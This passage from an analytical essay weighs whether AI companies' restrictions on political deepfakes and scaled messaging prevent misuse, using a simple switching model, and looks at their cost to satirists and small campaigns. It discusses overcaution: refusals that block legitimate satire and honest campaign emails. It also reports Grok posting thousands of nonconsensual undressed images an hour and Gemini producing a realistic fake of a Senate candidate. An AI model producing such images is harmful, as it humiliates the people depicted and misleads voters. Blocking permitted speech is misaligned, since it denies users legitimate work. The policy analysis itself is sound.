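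The best example of what happens when misuse takes almost no effort comes from outside politics. By early 2024, people had used open models to make vast numbers of fake sexual images. In late December 2025, users of X increasingly asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos that others had posted. The researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed one 24-hour period and found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day.

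Anyone with a decent graphics card could have made such pictures years earlier, so the sudden growth suggests that convenience matters a lot. But Grok also gave people an audience. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that the scale was unprecedented and that X effectively gave Grok a built-in way to distribute its images. Some users may have wanted the public humiliation more than the picture, or may have copied others. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the growth came from the easy tool and how much from the easy audience. People who want to influence an election may also be more persistent than people joining a cruel trend.

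The number of ElevenLabs voice clones in India dropped after the company began charging $1 a month. This is a small political parallel, though fear of being identified may explain the drop better than inconvenience does.

The main weakness of the friction argument is that obstacles work best on the least motivated people, who may do the least harm. The obstacles also get smaller over time. Running an open model once required typing commands, but a developer can now put one behind a simple website, which a blocked user can use with no more skill than the restricted model required.

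### A simple model

A short formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

**share of misuse prevented = d × b × (1 − s)**

A misuser is someone who sets out to deceive voters or fake public support. Here d is the share of misusers who would use a restricted tool if it let them, b is the share of those people whom the restrictions block, and s is the share of the blocked who switch to another tool and carry on.

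Suppose d is 0.8 and b is 0.5. Of 1,000 misusers, 800 would try a restricted tool, and the restrictions would stop 400 of them. How much misuse falls then depends on how many of those 400 switch to another tool.

| Share of the blocked who switch (s) | People who switch | People who give up | Share of misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 360 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 240 | 160 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 40 | 0.04 |

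All these numbers are illustrative. Two people can agree on how well a tool refuses and still disagree ninefold about how much misuse it prevents. Better refusals can't make up for easy switching. If 90% of blocked users switch, a tool that blocks every misuser prevents only 8% of misuse. Reducing switching to 80% would also prevent 8%, with no improvement in refusals.

#### What the evidence shows about each term

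The evidence on d comes mostly from fakes that carry a watermark. In July 2026, fact-checkers found Google's SynthID mark in a widely shared fake of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that it has debunked misleading content, including some about the Canadian politician Mark Carney, by spotting visible marks from Grok, Sora and the video generator Runway. So at least some misleading political content comes from hosted tools, but the share is unknown because fakes from open models usually have no mark.

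Refusal tests give some evidence about b, but they mostly measure single attempts, and users who keep trying are harder to block. On the other hand, b should also include people whose accounts the company closes and those who read the rules and never try.

The evidence is weakest on s. Some people do switch: CopyCop moved to a private server, and the Kennedy campaign changed chatbot suppliers. But people who give up rarely leave anything for investigators to find, so known cases will make switching look more common than it is.

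#### Counting people or counting fakes

The formula counts people, but some people make far more content than others. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 misusers are casual and make one fake each, while 50 are determined and make 100 each. If d stays at 0.8 and b at 0.5, and 30% of blocked casual users and all blocked determined users switch, the restrictions stop 266 people, or 27% of misusers, but only about 4% of the fakes.

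This favors the futility argument, perhaps too much. Mass-produced content often gets very little attention, as CopyCop's rewritten articles did, while one person's fake can spread widely. Harm would be the best measure, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which fakes people saw and believed.

### Three kinds of misuser

#### A named campaign

A campaign might want a realistic video of its opponent saying something false. Surveys of consultants suggest that campaigns mostly use hosted chatbots, so d is probably high for text, but the surveys provide less evidence about video. The value of b is uncertain because testers rarely behave like a campaign with a paid account and a consultant who knows how to word a request.

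A campaign can also switch easily to another AI service. Mozilla noted in January 2024 that companies were already selling AI services designed for political campaigns, including one that called itself an "ethical deepfake maker." Researchers who interviewed people in the industry for Lawfare found that the will to win often overrides voluntary norms, which are inconsistent and have no consequences for those who break them.

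Law and reputation still restrain campaigns, as Daepp and colleagues found in India. This restraint doesn't come from developers, since it applies whichever tool a campaign uses. However, it can make a developer's restrictions more effective, because a staff member who already has doubts about a video may drop it when a tool refuses to make it.

#### A lone prankster

Someone who wants to post a fake of the governor for fun probably starts with whatever app is on their phone, so d should be close to 1. Refusal tests are also most informative about this person, because testers too type a request into a consumer tool and reword it a few times.

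The result depends heavily on s, the share of blocked users who switch to another tool, which is unknown. With d at 0.95 and b at 0.5, restrictions prevent 43% of pranks if one blocked user in ten switches and 5% if nine in ten do. The friction argument is most plausible for pranks, because a prankster has little at stake and can easily find something else to do. Researchers could test this directly by asking volunteers to make a harmless picture, having the first tool refuse, and recording how many look for another.

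#### A state-backed network

For a network like CopyCop, the strongest evidence is on s, because its operators had the money and motive to replace hosted models. If 95% of such groups switch, restrictions stop only 2% of them, even if d is 0.8 and b is 0.5.

But d isn't zero even for these groups. OpenAI found operators in Russia using VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which suggests that hosted models were still worth some extra effort. Restrictions can also slow a network down, raise its expenses, or push it to a worse model. The formula leaves out these effects because it treats a restriction as a complete failure whenever someone switches models. It also leaves out what a developer learns from a hosted account before closing it, which may be the most useful result of restricting a state-backed group.

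### One lax hosted tool

A blocked user can turn to another company's hosted tool instead of an open model, if that tool will do the job. For most people the hosted tool is the better substitute, since it requires no graphics card or setup. Columbia Journalism Review found in 2025 that Grok and Meta AI would depict almost any public figure. In October 2026, less than a month before the midterms, a reporter used Google's Gemini to make a fake photo of Ken Paxton and Donald Trump on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's character (Novak 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Grimace makes the picture an obvious joke, but Gemini still produced a realistic image of a Senate candidate with the president.

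One such tool can substantially reduce the share of misuse that restrictions prevent. Suppose that half of blocked users give up at once and the rest try three other tools, each with an independent 10% chance of complying. About 27% of those who try other tools will succeed, so s is about 0.14. With the earlier values of d and b, restrictions prevent 35% of misuse. If one popular tool that never refuses is added and the other companies change nothing, everyone who looks for another tool will succeed. Then s rises to 0.5 and the share prevented falls to 20%.

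The same thing can happen within one company. After the outcry over sexualized images, xAI began requiring most users to have a paid subscription to generate images with Grok on X on January 9, 2026. The separate Grok app still generated images for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

A lax host can tighten its restrictions later. xAI acted within about two weeks of the images becoming common, and public pressure or a regulator could push a company to do more. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so its developer can only take precautions before release, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write, the company let vetted security partners test the model first and released the weights only after finishing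 its safety evaluations.

### What restrictions cost honest users

Honest users can also switch to less restricted tools. The easier switching is for everyone, the less misuse restrictions prevent and the less legitimate speech they block. The claim that restrictions burden *only* the honest is true only if honest people switch less often than dishonest ones. That is plausible for a campaign lawyer who insists on following every company's terms, but less so for a satirist, who may be at least as determined as a prankster and has no reason to hide.

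#### Satire and commentary

Refusals can block legitimate satire because a filter that detects a politician's face can't reliably tell whether the content is satirical. False refusals may also outnumber correct ones, since honest election requests are far more common than harmful ones.

Most published free-expression criticism is about laws. Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *The AI Election Panic*, argues that AI-generated content had limited impact in recent elections, so lawmakers should avoid outright bans on political deepfakes. The Oxford Internet Institute has published a similar warning that overly broad rules could miss the real threats to elections while discouraging legitimate speech. The argument also applies to companies, since a blanket block on likenesses stops caricature as well as fraud. But a company's refusal is milder than a law, because the user can still draw the caricature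 or make it with another tool without risking a fine.

Defenders of restrictions reply that deceiving voters harms people besides the politician in the picture. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes the idea that free-speech law can tolerate burdens on speech meant to remedy private harms, such as a damaged reputation, but not those meant to protect the institutions that hold governments accountable. The essay is also about law, but it helps explain why a company might refuse to make a fake that no politician would sue over, such as a picture of invented ballot fraud.

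Voters' answers depend on the question. In a poll by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, 47% put protecting free speech in politics ahead of stopping deceptive content, while 37% chose the reverse. Yet 85% in the Catawba College survey wanted to make deceptive AI content about candidates illegal. People may well support a ban in general but hesitate when a pollster mentions the risk to free speech. Neither question was about companies' own rules.

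#### Challengers with little money

Limits on AI may hurt challengers more than incumbents, since challengers use it more in what they publish. An incumbent who can't use ChatGPT to write 500 tailored emails can pay a consulting firm to write them, but a first-time candidate for a state legislature may have no staff to do it. This is an inference, because the study of candidates measured who used AI, not what happened to candidates when a tool refused their requests.

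The loss may be modest. OpenAI still allows its tools to be used for office work, and argues that this frees people to spend more time with voters. That should help campaigns with few staff the most. Anthropic's current policy also seems to allow honest, tailored emails. And unlimited automation wouldn't necessarily favor the poorer candidate, since a rich campaign can buy better voter data and pay to reach more people.

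The loss would be larger if many companies adopted OpenAI's limit. Bernard notes that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, already prohibits use for political campaigns. Widespread bans would make restrictions more effective against misuse by reducing switching, but they would also leave a challenger who wanted to send honest emails with fewer tools to use.

#### Who decides

Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of closed models have "unilateral control" over what those models will and won't do. This was a minor problem when few people used chatbots, but it becomes more serious as people rely on them to write and look things up. Kapoor and colleagues see open models as part of the answer, because anyone can change how an open model behaves. That ability limits developers' power, but it also makes their restrictions easier to evade.

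Companies may also restrict speech because a government wants them to. For much of 2024, Google limited what Gemini would say about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, according to FIRE. The Indian government had accused Google of breaking the law after the chatbot said some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist. A rule against election misinformation could give a company a respectable reason to comply with similar demands.

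Greg Lukianoff, who heads FIRE, worries that panic over AI could lead to "a small number of Americans deciding for everyone else" what people may say and ask. Chau, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, quotes him in an opinion piece and adds that measures short of a law can also discourage speech.

Defenders can answer that a company can't avoid making such decisions. Training a model to write fake letters from voters on request is also a choice, and the voters whose names appear on the letters had no say in it. A company also has some right to decide what it will help produce, just as a printer can turn down a leaflet. This defense is stronger when customers have several good alternatives than when a few companies with similar rules supply nearly everyone.

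The objection about private power therefore applies more to some rules than to others. Few people would defend a right to have a company fake a senator's confession, and banning that leaves critics free to attack the senator's real record. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging is harder to justify because it covers honest arguments and has no end date. The ban would be easier to judge if OpenAI published how many accounts it has restricted under the rule, how many users appealed, and how many of those users were ordinary campaigns.
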